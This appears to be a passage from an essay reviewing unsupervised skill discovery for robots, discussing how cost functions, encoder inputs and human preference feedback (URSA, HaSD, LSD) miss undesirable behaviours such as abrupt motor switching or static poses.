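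The trials include examples of what a constraint misses. Wolf and colleagues' cost function covers only the cart's position, and their agent learned to switch the motor abruptly between full force in one direction and full force in the other. They describe this as the best way to swing up the pole when actions are not penalised, but it might damage the motor on a real machine. URSA's critic penalises falling, so it would not penalise a robot that stood still in a hundred poses, as Cui and colleagues' robot did. Grillotti and colleagues do reward forward speed, but they acknowledge that the variety of skills depends critically on which variables the encoder receives. For example, leaving out the rear leg joints would probably make the robot use its rear legs in less varied ways.

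Human preferences can reduce trivial variation as well as harm. In another of Hussonnois and colleagues' experiments, the simulated human preferred trajectories that moved a box far from where it started. With all five robots, HaSD's skills then moved the box over more of the room than LSD's did. But adding a learned preference did not remove the need to choose what the encoder receives. In the Hazard-Room, the robots' readings of their distance to the hazards disrupted the LSD objective and led to static, repetitive skills, so the researchers hid those readings from the encoder by hand.

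People can also judge only what they see. In the test with real human feedback, the researchers compared drawings of the agent's path. Such drawings show whether a path crosses a hazard, but they would not show a robot dragging a leg or carrying a glass of water upside down.
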